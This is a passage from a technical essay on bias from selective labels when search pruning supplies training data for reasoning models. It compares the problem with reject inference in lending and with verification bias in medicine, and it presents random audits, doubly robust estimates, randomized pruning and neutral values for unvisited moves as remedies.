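De-Arteaga and colleagues warn, however, that experts may agree because they share a mistaken belief or a bias, and that we can't rule this out from the data alone. Shared errors can remove most of the benefit of adding evaluators. Suppose 400 of 1,000 branches are good, and each of three evaluators rejects 20% of the good branches and 80% of the bad ones. If their errors are independent, all three reject about 307 bad branches and only three good ones, so about 1% of the "bad" labels are wrong.

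Now suppose that 40 of the good branches use a division shortcut, and all three evaluators reject them all. If each evaluator rejects about 11% of the other good branches, its overall rejection rate for good branches is still 20%. But all three now reject about 40 of the same good branches, and 12% of the "bad" labels are wrong. Nearly all the wrong labels are for branches that use the same method, which is the most harmful pattern for training.

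Language models may often share blind spots, because developers train many of them on similar text or on each other's outputs. Repeated ratings from a single model are even less independent than ratings from different models.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest comparing how the method treats different demographic groups, which can reveal a possible bias but not prove one. A developer could similarly compare different ways of solving a problem. If all the evaluators reject 95% of division openings and 40% of multiplication openings, division may simply be worse for this policy, but division openings are an obvious place to check some outcomes.

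### How lenders fill in the outcomes of refused applicants

Lenders have a practical reason to estimate outcomes they didn't observe, because they will use a scorecard built from past borrowers to rate everyone who applies, including people they would have refused before. *Reject inference* covers methods that use refused applicants to build or test a scorecard. Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova (2021), in *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*, list augmentation, reweighting and extrapolation among the common approaches, and contrast them with the "known good-bad" approach, which treats the borrowers as if they were the whole population.

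For example, a lender might accept 600 of its 1,000 applicants, and 540 of those 600 might repay. If 280 of the 400 refused applicants would also have repaid, the true repayment rate is 82%, but the lender doesn't know this. Ignoring the refused applicants gives 90%, which is too high because the lender chose the safer applicants. Counting every refused applicant as a default gives 54%, which is too low because 70% of those labels are wrong.

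Counting refused applicants as defaulters is the exact counterpart of using verdict labels in search. It assumes that the old scorecard never refused anyone who would have repaid. A new scorecard trained on these labels partly copies the old one, just as an evaluator retrained on pruned branches partly copies its predecessor.

#### Extrapolation

A lender can instead fit a model to the accepted applicants and use it to predict the outcomes of the refused. This assumes that the pattern among accepted applicants continues below the cut-off. A natural next step is to add the predicted outcomes to the data and fit the model again, but this may achieve nothing. Suppose the model is a logistic regression, which predicts a probability $p_i$ for each applicant from the features $x_i$. Without a penalty on the coefficients, the fitted model satisfies

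$$\sum_{\text{accepted}} (y_i - p_i)\,x_i = 0.$$

If the lender adds each refused applicant to the data with the predicted probability $p_i$ as the outcome, that applicant contributes $(p_i - p_i)\,x_i = 0$ to the sum. The old coefficients still solve the equation, so the second model is identical to the first. Rounding the predictions to "good" or "bad" does change the coefficients, but only because it treats predictions as observed outcomes.

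If a developer trains an evaluator on followed branches, uses it to label the pruned ones, and then retrains on everything, the new labels contain no information about how the pruned branches would have ended. Like any extrapolation from the log, they are most believable for branches that scored just below the cut-off.

#### Reweighting

Reweighting gives some accepted applicants more weight so that the accepted group resembles all applicants. One common version, which lenders often call augmentation, sorts applicants into bands by their estimated chance of acceptance and applies the inverse probability weights described earlier. This works only if the accepted applicants in each band resemble the rejected ones.

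Accepted applicants with low scores are often unusual. Suppose a loan officer meets 100 applicants with low scores, approves the ten who seem most reliable, and nine repay. Reweighting would count each of the ten borrowers ten times and estimate that 90 of the 100 would have repaid. If only 50 of the 90 rejected applicants would have repaid, the true number is 59. The estimate is too high because the officer chose the ten using information that wasn't on the form.

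Reweighting can work better in search than in lending, but only if the developer has built the search to follow some low-scoring branches at random. Those branches can then be given extra weight to represent similar ones that the search dropped. A loan officer's exceptions are less reliable for this purpose because the officer may have chosen them using information that isn't in the data. If the search instead uses a fixed cut-off, it follows no branches below that score, so there are no results there to reweight.

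#### Tests with a lender that accepted nearly everyone

Researchers can test reject inference properly if a lender accepted almost every applicant. They hide the outcomes of applicants whom a stricter lender would have refused, apply a correction, and compare the result with the actual outcomes. Banasik, Crook and Thomas did this in 2003. A model fitted only to applicants whom the lender's normal rule would have accepted was almost as accurate for all applicants as a model fitted to everyone, so a correction could improve little. In later work with similar data, Crook and Banasik found that extrapolation made almost no difference and that reweighting tended to make predictions worse.

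A simulation in the 2003 study is closer to tree search because it trained models only on the safest groups of applicants. This lowered the models' accuracy across the whole applicant population. Testing a model on the same safe group it was trained on also overstated its accuracy, sometimes by a lot. A beam search that keeps eight of 64 candidates is at least as selective as a very cautious lender, so the small effect of the normal lending rule shouldn't reassure a developer.

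Coston and colleagues view extrapolation more favorably, although they study fairness more than accuracy. They look for scorecards that perform about as well as an existing one but have smaller differences between demographic groups, measured across all applicants. They find that extrapolation can achieve smaller differences than reweighting. Their method assumes that outcomes are missing at random, which can hold in a search log even where overlap fails.

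### Heckman's correction

Extrapolation and reweighting both fail if the decision-maker used relevant information that the record lacks. Liu and colleagues, in their work on fairness and accuracy, trace the study of such selection in econometrics back to papers such as Heckman's from 1979. Heckman's correction treats the hidden information as something that a second equation can detect. For a lender, the two equations are

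$$D = 1 \text{ if } z^\top\gamma + u > 0, \qquad Y^* = x^\top\beta + \varepsilon.$$

The left equation describes approval, and the right one describes the outcome, such as the percentage of the loan the borrower repays. The vectors $z$ and $x$ contain recorded features, with weights $\gamma$ and $\beta$. The terms $u$ and $\varepsilon$ stand for everything unrecorded. If a loan officer notices signs of reliability that the form omits, $u$ and $\varepsilon$ tend to be high together.

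Heckman's procedure has two steps:

1. Fit the approval equation to all applicants, accepted and refused, and calculate for each accepted applicant the quantity $\lambda = \phi(z^\top\gamma)/\Phi(z^\top\gamma)$. Here $\phi$ is the height of the standard normal curve, and $\Phi$ is the area under it up to that point, which equals the chance of approval.
2. Fit the outcome equation to the accepted applicants, with $\lambda$ as an additional feature.

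The second step works because, if $u$ and $\varepsilon$ follow a joint normal distribution, the average outcome among accepted applicants is

$$E[Y^* \mid x, z, D = 1] = x^\top\beta + \rho\sigma\lambda,$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between $u$ and $\varepsilon$, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of $\varepsilon$. The quantity $\lambda$ measures how favorable the hidden information must have been, on average, for the lender to approve the applicant. It is about 0.2 for someone with a 90% chance of approval and about 1.75 for someone with a 10% chance. If $\rho\sigma$ is 5 percentage points, the first applicant would repay about 1 point more of the loan than the record alone predicts, and the second nearly 9 points more. Leaving out that bonus gives a prediction for everyone with the same record, whether accepted or refused.

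The correction assumes that the hidden terms follow a joint normal distribution, and its formula for the bonus is wrong if they don't. The approval equation should also contain a feature that affects approval but not repayment, such as which officer handled the application. Without one, the estimate depends on the exact shape of $\lambda$, which is close to a straight line over much of its range, so its effect is hard to separate from those of the ordinary features. For outcomes with only two values, such as repaid or defaulted, researchers use a related model that fits both equations together. Banasik, Crook and Thomas found that this model sometimes brought a small improvement.

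Heckman's correction has no effect when the search log is complete. The score and the cut-off determine which branches are followed, so there is no hidden term $u$. Every followed branch has an estimated 100% chance of being followed, so $\lambda$ is zero. The outcomes of the pruned branches are still missing because of a lack of overlap, which this method doesn't address.

If the scores are lost, the correction could in principle help. A developer who had varied the cut-off at random would have an ideal feature for the approval equation, because the cut-off affects which branches the search follows but not how good they are. The assumption that errors are normally distributed is harder to defend. An evaluator that rates most steps sensibly but always rejects one sound method will produce two separate groups of errors, which a single normal curve would describe badly. If the cut-off varied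 widely enough, a developer could compare outcomes directly without assuming a normal distribution.

### Verification bias in medicine

Doctors face a similar gap when only patients who look ill get the definitive test, and medical researchers call the resulting error *verification bias*. In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) trained three models to predict from heart recordings which patients would need a procedure to restore blood flow. Among patients whom doctors had sent for an invasive test, the models ranked a random patient who needed the procedure above one who didn't 74% to 77% of the time. Among untested patients, they ranked those who later had a serious cardiac event above the others only 38% to 48% of the time, which is worse than guessing. The figures aren't strictly comparable because the outcomes differ, but the paper also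 shows how a ranking can reverse. A patient with a normal recording gets the test only if something else looks alarming, so normal recordings seem dangerous among tested patients. A process reward model could learn a similar false pattern if it read only the latest step while the evaluator that chose its training data read the whole branch. Odd-looking steps would seem safe because the evaluator would have kept only those that followed convincing earlier work.

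### Which assumptions a search pipeline meets

| Method | Main assumption | Does a search pipeline meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Contraction | The stricter rule rejects whatever the lenient one rejects | Often, and a developer can check by rerunning both evaluators |
| Random assignment to evaluators | The evaluator affects the outcome only by letting the branch go ahead | Yes, if branches don't compete for places and plain rollouts finish them |
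| Success rate from an instrument | Branches on which evaluators disagree are typical of others with the same record | Yes between two cut-offs if the record includes the score, but not below both |
| Agreement among evaluators | A branch that all evaluators reject is bad | Uncertain, because evaluators may share a blind spot |
| Counting refusals as bad | The evaluator never rejects a good branch | No |
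| Extrapolation | The pattern among followed branches continues below the cut-off | Plausible near the cut-off, unknown far below it |
| Reweighting | Every kind of branch sometimes goes ahead, and those that do are typical | Not with a fixed cut-off, but yes if the search follows some at random |
| Heckman's correction | Hidden influences follow a joint normal distribution | Doubtful without the scores, and irrelevant with them |

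## What does following a random sample of pruned branches reveal, and at what cost?

To find out how refused applicants would have repaid, a lender has to lend to some of them and absorb the defaults. A developer can get the same information about pruned branches by spending computation, and a wrong answer harms nobody. An audit has four steps:

1. Save the text of every pruned branch and the version of the policy that ran the search.
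2. For each pruned branch, draw at random whether to follow it, with a known probability $p$.
3. Let the policy finish each chosen branch once, with no further pruning, and check the final answer.
4. Count each result $1/p$ times, once for the branch itself and the rest for the branches that the draw passed over.

Let $A_i$ be 1 if the audit follows branch $i$ and 0 if it doesn't, and let $p_i$ be the branch's chance of selection. Let $Y_i$ be 1 if its rollout reaches the right answer and 0 otherwise. The estimated share of the $N$ pruned branches that would have succeeded is

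$$\hat{\gamma} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{A_i Y_i}{p_i}.$$

This is right on average because $A_i$ equals 1 with probability $p_i$, so the expected value of $A_i Y_i / p_i$ is $Y_i$. It is the inverse probability weighting described earlier, except that the developer sets the probabilities instead of inferring them from the log. Overlap holds because the developer chose $p$, and the outcomes are missing at random because a random draw can't depend on how a branch would have ended. Both conditions hold even for a division shortcut that scored 2 out of 10.

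### A worked audit

Suppose a search has pruned 10,000 branches. Before an audit, the log is consistent with any number of them, from zero to 10,000, reaching the right answer. The developer then draws 500 at random, so $p$ is 5%. If 55 of the 500 reach the right answer, the estimated false share is 11%. The standard error is $\sqrt{0.11 \times 0.89 / 500}$, or 1.4 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of about 8% to 14%. Each audited branch represents 20 pruned branches, so the estimated number that would reach the right answer is 1,100, plus or minus about 300.

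The width of the interval depends almost entirely on how many branches the developer audits, so 500 audits from a million pruned branches would be about as precise as 500 from a smaller pool. Halving the width takes four times as many audits. Finding no successes in 500 audits would not prove that there are none, but it would put the false share below about 0.6%. The ESPO experiment finished every stopped rollout, which is an audit with $p = 1$.

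*DUET* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of saving computation in reinforcement learning. Its ordinary training run generated 1,024 complete rollouts in each of 232 steps. By comparison, an audit of 500 branches equals about half the rollouts in one step, or 0.2% of those in the whole run.

The same 500 rollouts can help locate the errors. Suppose 40 of the audited branches open with division and 24 of those succeed, while 31 of the other 460 succeed. The estimated false share is then 60% for division openings (with an interval of 45% to 75%) and about 7% for everything else. Division openings make up 8% of the pruned branches but 44% of the hidden successes. This breakdown matters more for training than the average does, because a policy abandons a method that is consistently mislabeled. The developer should choose the groups before looking at the outcomes, because when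 there are many small groups, some will have high rates by chance. Rare methods also need a higher audit rate. If only 50 pruned branches use some method, a 5% audit will typically follow two or three of them.

The false share can differ from the share of preference pairs in the wrong order. To assess the pairs, the developer also has to run one rollout from each audited branch's preferred sibling. If 62% of those rollouts succeed, compared with 11% from the pruned branches, the average of $V(w) - V(l)$ is 51 percentage points, and the pairs are correctly ordered on average. Among the division pairs, the two rates might be 62% and 60%, in which case training on them would suppress the shortcut for almost no gain.

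### Why it is harder to train on the audited branches

A developer could also replace the verdict labels with the audited outcomes, each with a weight of 20. The training update would still be right on average, but very noisy. If a branch contributes $g$ to the update, weighting it by $1/p$ adds a variance of $(1/p - 1)g^2$, which is $19g^2$ at an audit rate of $p = 5\%$. A batch with 20 pruned branches has a 36% chance of containing no audited branch. Each audited branch has as much influence as 20 ordinary examples, and any quirks in its wording get the same extra weight.

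*Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026) analyses the same trade-off for a different kind of weight, which corrects for changes in the policy since it generated the training text. It shows that large weights can increase the variance of the update, and that dropping the weights removes some of this variance but adds bias. In an audit, dropping the weights would make 500 branches count as 500 instead of 10,000, so the training data would underrepresent the kinds of branches that the search usually prunes.

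It is often better to use the audit to choose which verdict labels to use. In the example, the developer could discard the "bad" labels on division openings and keep the other "bad" labels, about 93% of which are right. This relies only on group averages, which can be measured well with a few hundred rollouts.

### Correcting a model's predictions

Plain weighting makes no use of the text of the 9,500 branches that nobody followed. A model that predicts success from the text covers all 10,000, but its predictions may be wrong. The model could be the evaluator itself, with its scores converted into probabilities. The *doubly robust* estimate starts with the model's prediction $m(x_i)$ for every branch and adds the weighted error on the audited ones:

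$$\hat{\gamma}_{\text{DR}} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left[ m(x_i) + \frac{A_i}{p_i}\big(Y_i - m(x_i)\big) \right].$$

Suppose the model predicts 600 successes among the 10,000 pruned branches. It predicts 32 among the 500 audited branches, but 55 succeed. Each audited branch represents 20 pruned ones, so the shortfall of 23 scales to 460, and the corrected estimate is 600 + 460 = 1,060 successes, or 10.6%. Plain weighting gives 55 × 20 = 1,100. The corrected estimate is lower because the sample happened to contain branches that the model rated slightly more promising than average. A typical sample of 500 would have 30 predicted successes instead of 32, and the correction removes the extra two, which account for 40 successes after weighting.

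*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) says the two ingredients fail in complementary ways, the predictions through bias and the weights through variance. *Doubly Robust Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2025), which uses a version of the formula inside the search itself, states the usual guarantee that the estimate is unbiased if either the weights or the value model is right. In an audit, the weights are right because the developer set the probabilities, so the estimate is unbiased with any value model, even one that always predicts failure. With that model, the formula reduces to plain weighting.

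A good model makes the estimate more precise. If its predictions have a correlation of 0.5 with the outcomes, they explain a quarter of the variance, and 375 audits with the model are about as informative as 500 without it. An evaluator's scores will probably correlate less with the outcomes among pruned branches than among all branches, because the pruned group excludes the high-scoring branches.

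*Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (2026) points out that a poor model leaves the estimate unbiased but can make it noisier than the estimate from plain weighting. If the model gave half of the branches a 90% chance and the other half 10%, regardless of their outcomes, the standard error in the example would rise from 1.4 to about 2.3 percentage points. The developer has to choose between the two estimates before seeing the results, because picking the more convenient one afterwards would invalidate the interval.

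The model must not be fitted to the same outcomes that are later used to correct it. If it had memorized all 500 results, it would show no error on them, so the correction would be zero and the estimate would rest on the model's predictions alone. The standard solution is to divide the audited branches into, say, five parts and use each part to correct a model fitted to the other four. A model fitted only to branches that the search followed is also acceptable. It has to extrapolate below the cut-off, as some lenders' models do for refused applicants, but here the audit measures the error.

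Without random follow-up, the doubly robust formula can fail badly. In *JUBILEE*, Prado, de Jesus and colleagues (2026) simulated debt collection with a million loans at a time, so that they could calculate each collection policy's true value. In some runs, factors missing from the log influenced how the collector treated each borrower. Several log-based methods then agreed closely on an estimate that undervalued a policy of visiting borrowers at home by about a fifth, and most of the intervals from a simple doubly robust method missed the true value. Estimates from decisions that the simulation had made at random, with known probabilities, avoided the large error, but their intervals were about three times as wide, often too wide to identify the best policy.

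A complete search log has no hidden factors of this kind, but the formula fails there too, because branches below the cut-off have no valid weight and no outcomes to check the model against.

### Which branches to audit

A uniform rate is the easiest to analyse, but some branches are more informative than others. A few audits are enough to establish that almost every branch in a group fails, but a group in which a third succeed needs more. Hu and colleagues prove a version of a classical rule for reinforcement learning, in which the number of rollouts for each problem should be proportional to the standard deviation of the results and inversely proportional to the square root of the compute each rollout takes. The same rule works for the audit rates of groups of branches. If one group's rollouts take four times as much compute as another's and their results vary equally, its audit rate should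 be half as high.

The table applies the rule to the 10,000 branches, assuming equal costs and that the 1,100 hidden successes are concentrated near the cut-off.

| | Pruned branches | Would succeed | Uniform audits | Audits under the rule | Weight under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near the cut-off | 2,000 | 35% | 100 | 177 | 11.3 |
| Far below it | 8,000 | 5% | 400 | 323 | 24.8 |

The standard error falls from 1.4 to 1.2 percentage points, a useful but modest improvement. Estimating roughly how much each group varies also requires a small uniform audit.

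Because branches are sampled at unequal rates, it is essential to record every branch's selection probability at the time of the draw. Under the rule, about 62 of the 177 audits near the cut-off would succeed, as would about 16 of the 323 far below it. Pooling them without weights gives 78 out of 500, or 15.6%, well above the true 11%. Using the weights in the table gives 11%.

Branches on which evaluators disagree are also worth auditing more often, because their outcomes are usually in doubt and the results help to show which evaluator to trust. But auditing only disagreements would never find errors that all the evaluators share, and auditing only branches near the cut-off would miss the 400 hidden successes far below it. Auditing every pruned branch at some minimum rate prevents both failures. The rate can also depend on depth. A rollout from an early branch is longer and takes more compute,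 so the rule gives early branches a lower rate than late ones whose results vary equally.

### One rollout or several

A single rollout from a branch with a step value of 0.6 fails 40% of the time. These chance failures average out over 500 branches, so one rollout each is enough to measure the false share. One rollout per branch is also the best use of a fixed number of rollouts, because running four from each of 125 branches would never reduce the standard error and would double it if all four always ended the same way.

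One rollout is poor evidence for judging a particular branch. *Double-Rollout Reinforcement Learning with Sampling-based Reward Estimation* (2026) describes an experiment in which two 30-billion-parameter models solved mathematics problems. The researchers kept the first 90% of the reasoning in each solution and sampled again from there. A substantial fraction of the wrong solutions contained reasoning that was on its way to a right answer.

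Many branches are more clear-cut than that. Hwang and Kim (2026), in *PS-PPO*, ran 32 continuations from the halfway point of solutions to MATH-500 problems. For 73% of the problems, at least 80% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's continuations succeeded. But about one in six of the solutions that ended correctly had a success rate below 80% at the halfway point. The solutions tested were the model's most probable ones, and branches that an evaluator has rejected may be less clear-cut.

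Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *ThoughtFold*, use a stricter test to decide whether a model can skip some of its reasoning. They take a chain of reasoning that led to the right answer, remove steps from it, and have the model answer from what remains. To avoid relying on one lucky or unlucky sample, they run four rollouts and accept the shortened chain if at least three are correct. A chain with success probability $V$ passes with probability

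$$4V^3(1-V) + V^4.$$

The chance of being accepted is 95% for a chain that succeeds nine times in ten, 31% for one that succeeds half the time, and 3% for one that succeeds one time in five. The rule therefore keeps most weak chains out of the accepted group, but it also rejects many usable ones. In ThoughtFold's training algorithm, a shortened chain that fails becomes the dispreferred member of a pair, and the shortest working chain found so far becomes the preferred member. The pair implies only that the failed chain is worse than the preferred one, not that it is bad, and this ordering will often be correct.

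The trained models used 39% to 56% fewer tokens with slightly higher accuracy, but Liu, Shen and colleagues did not compare four rollouts with one, so these gains can't be attributed to the rule. Their candidates are also shortened versions of successful chains, not branches that a search rejected. For pruned branches, the same rule would suit a developer who wants a small set of reliable "good" labels. A reliable "bad" label would need a different threshold, such as no successes in 16 rollouts.

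### Building the random choice into the search

A developer can make the pruning itself random instead of auditing afterwards. Physicists have long used a method called *Russian roulette* in particle simulations. When a particle becomes unlikely to affect the result, the program ends its path with some probability and increases the weight of the survivors to compensate. In a tree search, a branch that scores below the cut-off might have a 20% chance of surviving and count five times if it does.

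The weights multiply if a branch must survive several such draws. Three rounds at 20% leave one branch in 125, with a weight of 125. A search can avoid this by running any branch that survives one draw to its answer without further pruning. Plain rollouts are also the right choice for measuring step value, because further search may make a branch succeed more often than the policy would alone.

DUET comes closest to a working example, although it prunes by length rather than by an evaluator's score. Its gate normally stops a rollout that has run longer than about 80% of recent ones and still contains no recognizable final answer. With a small probability $\varepsilon$, it lets such a rollout finish and weights it by $1/\varepsilon$. DUET leaves stopped rollouts out of the update, whereas ESPO labels them as failures. Hu and colleagues use the same argument as for an audit to prove that each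 rollout's contribution is then correct on average.

In practice, some bias returns because the training method compares each reward with the average for the same problem, and that average includes the stopped rollouts. When Hu and colleagues replayed 253,232 rollouts, they found that stopping had lowered the average reward in the affected groups by 0.17 to 0.19, on a scale where a correct answer normally earns 1. This made the training signal from the surviving rollouts about 14% larger. The proof requires a comparison value that doesn't depend on which rollouts survived, such as an average from earlier attempts at the same problem.

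Hu and colleagues also varied $\varepsilon$ from 1% to 20% with a 1.7-billion-parameter model. Accuracy on MATH-500 stayed between 61.4% and 62.1%, while the speedup over ordinary training with twice the rollout budget fell from 3.13 times to 1.94 times. Continuing more of the long rollouts therefore slowed training without visibly improving accuracy. The experiment did not include $\varepsilon = 0$, so it can't show whether continuing a few of them is better than continuing none.

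The weights added little noise in these runs. At $\varepsilon = 1\%$, the average squared size of a rollout's contribution never exceeded 1.5 times its normal value, partly because the policy learned to finish before the gate. The weights would add more noise in a tree search, which prunes most of its branches. If 75% of branches face the draw, survivors carry a weight of 20, and all contributions are similar in size before weighting, the same quantity rises to about 15 times its normal value. Random survival at such low rates is better for measuring the evaluator's errors than for supplying the policy's training data.

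#### Random places in a beam

A beam search can fill some of its places at random. The search that Yu and colleagues studied, which kept eight of 64 candidates, could fill seven places by score and draw the eighth at random from the remaining 57. Each of those 57 would then have a known 1 in 57 chance of being kept, but the random draw would take up an eighth of the beam. It may even help the search, because nearly random selection kept a good candidate more often than choosing the eight highest-scoring candidates did.

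*Particle resampling* fills every place at random, drawing branches with replacement in proportion to their scores, so a good branch may appear several times. With four places to fill and four branches scoring 9, 3, 2 and 2, the expected numbers of copies are 2.25, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.5. To estimate the average outcome of the original four, the developer divides each copy's result by its branch's expected number of copies before averaging, so a copy of a branch with a score of 2 counts twice. Every branch with a positive score has a chance of being drawn. After many rounds, however, all the surviving branches tend to descend from one early step, which leaves little information about the alternatives to that step.

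#### Random survival after the outcome is known

PS-PPO also uses survival probabilities and inverse weights, but applies them to training tokens rather than to outcomes. The policy finishes every rollout and receives its reward before the method draws a random cut-off point. Training then uses only the tokens up to that point and weights token $t$ by $1/\xi_t$, where $\xi_t$ is the probability that the cut-off falls at or after it. Because every rollout receives a reward, there are no selective labels to correct. The method doesn't reduce the number of rollouts, but each step of the update stage took 33% to 45% less time.

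Hwang and Kim's paper does provide some evidence about noisy weights. They tried average lengths of 64, 128, 256 and 512 tokens for the part of each solution used in training. The weights are meant to keep the expected update the same at every length. Average accuracy over six benchmarks was 37.5% to 37.9% at the three longer settings but 34.0% at 64 tokens, where the weights are largest. Several of the benchmarks are small, but the drop is what one would expect if very noisy weights hurt training even when the expected update is correct.

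### What an audit cannot measure

An audit measures success under the current policy. Suppose the false share falls from 11% before a round of training to 6% in the next search. The evaluator may have become more accurate, or the policy may have become worse at finishing the branches that the evaluator rejects. Running the new policy on the 500 branches from the old audit helps distinguish these explanations, because only the policy has changed.

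An audit's results are easier to apply to new problems than to a new policy. Ulichney and Coston derive a doubly robust estimate for settings where the population also changes, giving more weight to the kinds of cases common in the new population. A developer could use it to apply an audit of school problems to competition problems. The audit would have to include every kind of branch found in the competition problems, and branches with the same record would have to succeed equally often in both sets. A new policy can break the second condition by changing the success rate of an identical branch.

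Rollouts also take much more time and compute in some settings than in others. Gholipour and colleagues report that they take up from 49% to over 90% of the time in a training step for reasoning models. For agents that use tools, each rollout also includes waiting for the tools and repeatedly processing a growing context. If a task takes half an hour, 500 audits take 250 hours of running time, although many can run in parallel. The text of a pruned branch may not be enough to restart it, because the agent may have edited files or changed a database. In that case, the developer needs a saved copy of the whole environment at the point of pruning.

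Audits also need checkable answers, so Hu and colleagues limited their experiments to mathematics, code and short factual answers. The policy can finish a pruned coaching conversation, but a judge still has to score the result.

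## What can be done when pruned branches cannot be followed?

A pruned branch can't be restarted if the original policy or the agent's environment is no longer available. Even if it can be, without an answer key the developer would learn little about whether it succeeds. The developer then has to decide whether and how to use pruned branches in training without knowing whether they would have succeeded.

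### Leaving the branches out

Training only on branches that reached an answer requires the fewest assumptions. For preference pairs, this means keeping a pair only if the search finished at least one solution from each step in the pair.

The number of preference pairs left without the pruned branches depends on the search. Monte Carlo tree search often finishes solutions from several siblings, so many pairs remain. A search that continues from only one of ten candidate steps leaves no pairs, so the developer can only train the model to imitate the successful paths. In the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, this gave lower accuracy than training on preference pairs.

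Training still affects a step that is left out, because the probabilities of all possible next steps add up to 1. If training raises "48 × 20 = 960" from 50% to 75% and the alternatives shrink in proportion, the division shortcut falls from 20% to 10%. But the update doesn't single out the division shortcut the way a preference pair would.

In *Selective Rollout*, Zhai and Wang (2026) use this option in reinforcement learning. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, with eight attempts per task and up to 30 actions per attempt. In about 40% of the groups of eight, all the attempts succeeded or all failed, so there was nothing to compare and the group had no effect on the policy.

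The method tries to detect such groups after ten actions. For each pair of attempts in a group, it counts how many actions must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one sequence into the other, and divides that count by the length of the longer sequence. If these distances average less than 0.12, the method stops the whole group and drops it from the update.

The rule therefore stops attempts because they are alike, not because they look bad. In a test on 100 completed groups, it selected 21. Of these, ten had failed throughout, seven had succeeded throughout, and four had mixed results. Recording stopped attempts as failures, as ESPO does, would have mislabeled every unfinished attempt in the seven successful groups. The four mixed groups all involved the same kind of task, in which the model searched drawers in a fixed order and succeeded only if the object turned up early. Dropping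 these groups loses evidence about that kind of task, but it doesn't train the model on false labels.

Zhai and Wang then trained with and without the rule on four random seeds. The rule reduced training time by 10.7% on average. Success on 50 held-out tasks averaged 44.0% with the rule and 41.5% without it, a difference that is not statistically significant. The differences for individual seeds were +4, +6, +2 and −2 percentage points, where 2 points is one task.

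They attribute the gain to larger gradient steps. Each update averages over all attempts in the batch, including those that contribute nothing. The rule lowered the share of such attempts from about 40% to 28%, which should have increased the gradient by a factor of 0.72/0.60 = 1.20. The measured factor was 1.16, close to the prediction, but this doesn't show that larger gradients improved the policy. Their optimizer, AdamW, divides each update by a running measure of recent gradient sizes, so a uniform increase should barely change the step. Training without the rule at a 16% higher learning rate would test the explanation more directly. It is safer to conclude only that dropping the stopped groups did no measurable harm.

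### Giving unfollowed steps a neutral value

Game-playing programs also have to learn from searches that leave many moves untried. AlphaZero, which mastered Go and chess, trains its policy to match how often the search visited each move. A move with no visits gets a target probability of zero, as if the search had shown it to be bad. Danihelka, Guez and colleagues (2022), in *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel*, replace this rule in a program called Gumbel MuZero. They give each unvisited move the policy's own average value:

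$$\bar{q}(a) = \begin{cases} q(a) & \text{if } N(a) > 0, \\ v_\pi & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases} \qquad v_\pi = \sum_a \pi(a)\, q(a).$$

Here $N(a)$ is the number of visits to move $a$, $q(a)$ is its value, and $\pi(a)$ is its probability under the policy. Nobody can calculate $v_\pi$ exactly while some values are unknown, so the program estimates it with a value network and the values of the visited moves. The policy then trains toward

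$$\pi'(a) \propto \pi(a)\, \exp\!\big(\sigma(\bar{q}(a))\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is now any increasing function. Visited moves gain weight if they are better than average and lose weight if they are worse. Unvisited moves count as exactly average, so they are neither rewarded nor penalized.

The table applies this to the opening steps for 48 × 25, with invented probabilities. The search follows the first two steps but not the division. The policy's average success rate is 0.68, and $\sigma(q) = 2q$.

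| Opening step | Probability before | Value found | Target if division counts as average (0.68) | Target if division counts as a loss (0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "48 × 20 = 960" | 50% | 0.95 | 75% | 86% |
| The step with the mistake | 30% | 0.05 | 7% | 9% |
| "48 ÷ 4 = 12" | 20% | none | 17% | 5% |

When division is given the neutral value, it loses only a little probability, which goes to the step that did well. When it is counted as a loss, its probability falls to a quarter of what it was. If division actually succeeds 95% of the time, the overall success rate is about 88% with the neutral value and 87% when division is counted as a loss, so a benchmark would hardly show that the policy in the second case had nearly stopped using the division shortcut.

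Danihelka and colleagues prove that the new target is at least as good as the old policy if $v_\pi$ and the values of the visited moves are correct. This is because a move that is better than the average of all moves is also better than the average of the others, so shifting probability to it from the others can't lower the expected result. The proof doesn't require the value of any particular unvisited move. *Iterative Gumbel Planning for Continuous Control* (2026), which builds on this method, also names reliable value estimates as a condition.

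For reasoning problems, the average outcome $v_\pi$ can be easier to obtain than the missing outcomes of pruned branches. Ordinary attempts at a problem, sampled without pruning, can be used to estimate $v_\pi$ for the opening steps, and a developer may already have such attempts. A value model trained with pruned branches labeled as failures would underestimate $v_\pi$, which would bring back part of the penalty.

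The neutral value ignores the evaluator's estimate, which is often right. If the search had followed the division and pruned the mistake, the mistake would have kept a 20% share, compared with 7% if the search had followed all three steps. Chess programmers sometimes choose a lower value. Lc0's *Alphazero Primer* explains that this chess program values an unvisited move at the current position's value minus a penalty, because moves to which the policy assigns low probability are likely to be worse. Lc0 uses this value to decide what to search next, not to train the policy. In training, the same penalty would discourage unusual methods.

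A target that is safe for training can still be risky to use for choosing moves. *Particle Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) warns that the filled-in values can leave a lot of probability on unvisited moves, which may be catastrophic where one bad move ends the game. Its program therefore plays only moves it has visited.

In 9×9 Go, the earlier program MuZero failed to learn with 16 or fewer simulated moves per turn, while Gumbel MuZero learned with only two. Gumbel MuZero also uses a different method to choose which moves to search, so the neutral values explain only part of the improvement. The experiments covered Go, chess and Atari games, which have a fixed list of moves. A language model can write countless next steps, so a developer would have to limit the formula to the steps the policy proposed.

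### Softening the label

A developer who wants to keep every preference pair can tell the training method that some pairs are in the wrong order. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues compare two ways of doing this. Let $\mathcal{L}(w,l)$ be the DPO loss when the label prefers $w$ to $l$, and let $\varepsilon$ be the assumed share of reversed pairs. *Conservative DPO* mixes in some of the loss for the opposite order:

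$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cons}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L}(w,l) + \varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}(l,w).$$

This stops the policy from becoming too sure of any pair. If every pair carried the same label each time, the implied preference would settle at $1-\varepsilon$ instead of continuing toward 100%. The *noise-corrected* version, which Ray Chowdhury and colleagues call robust DPO, subtracts the opposite loss and rescales the result:

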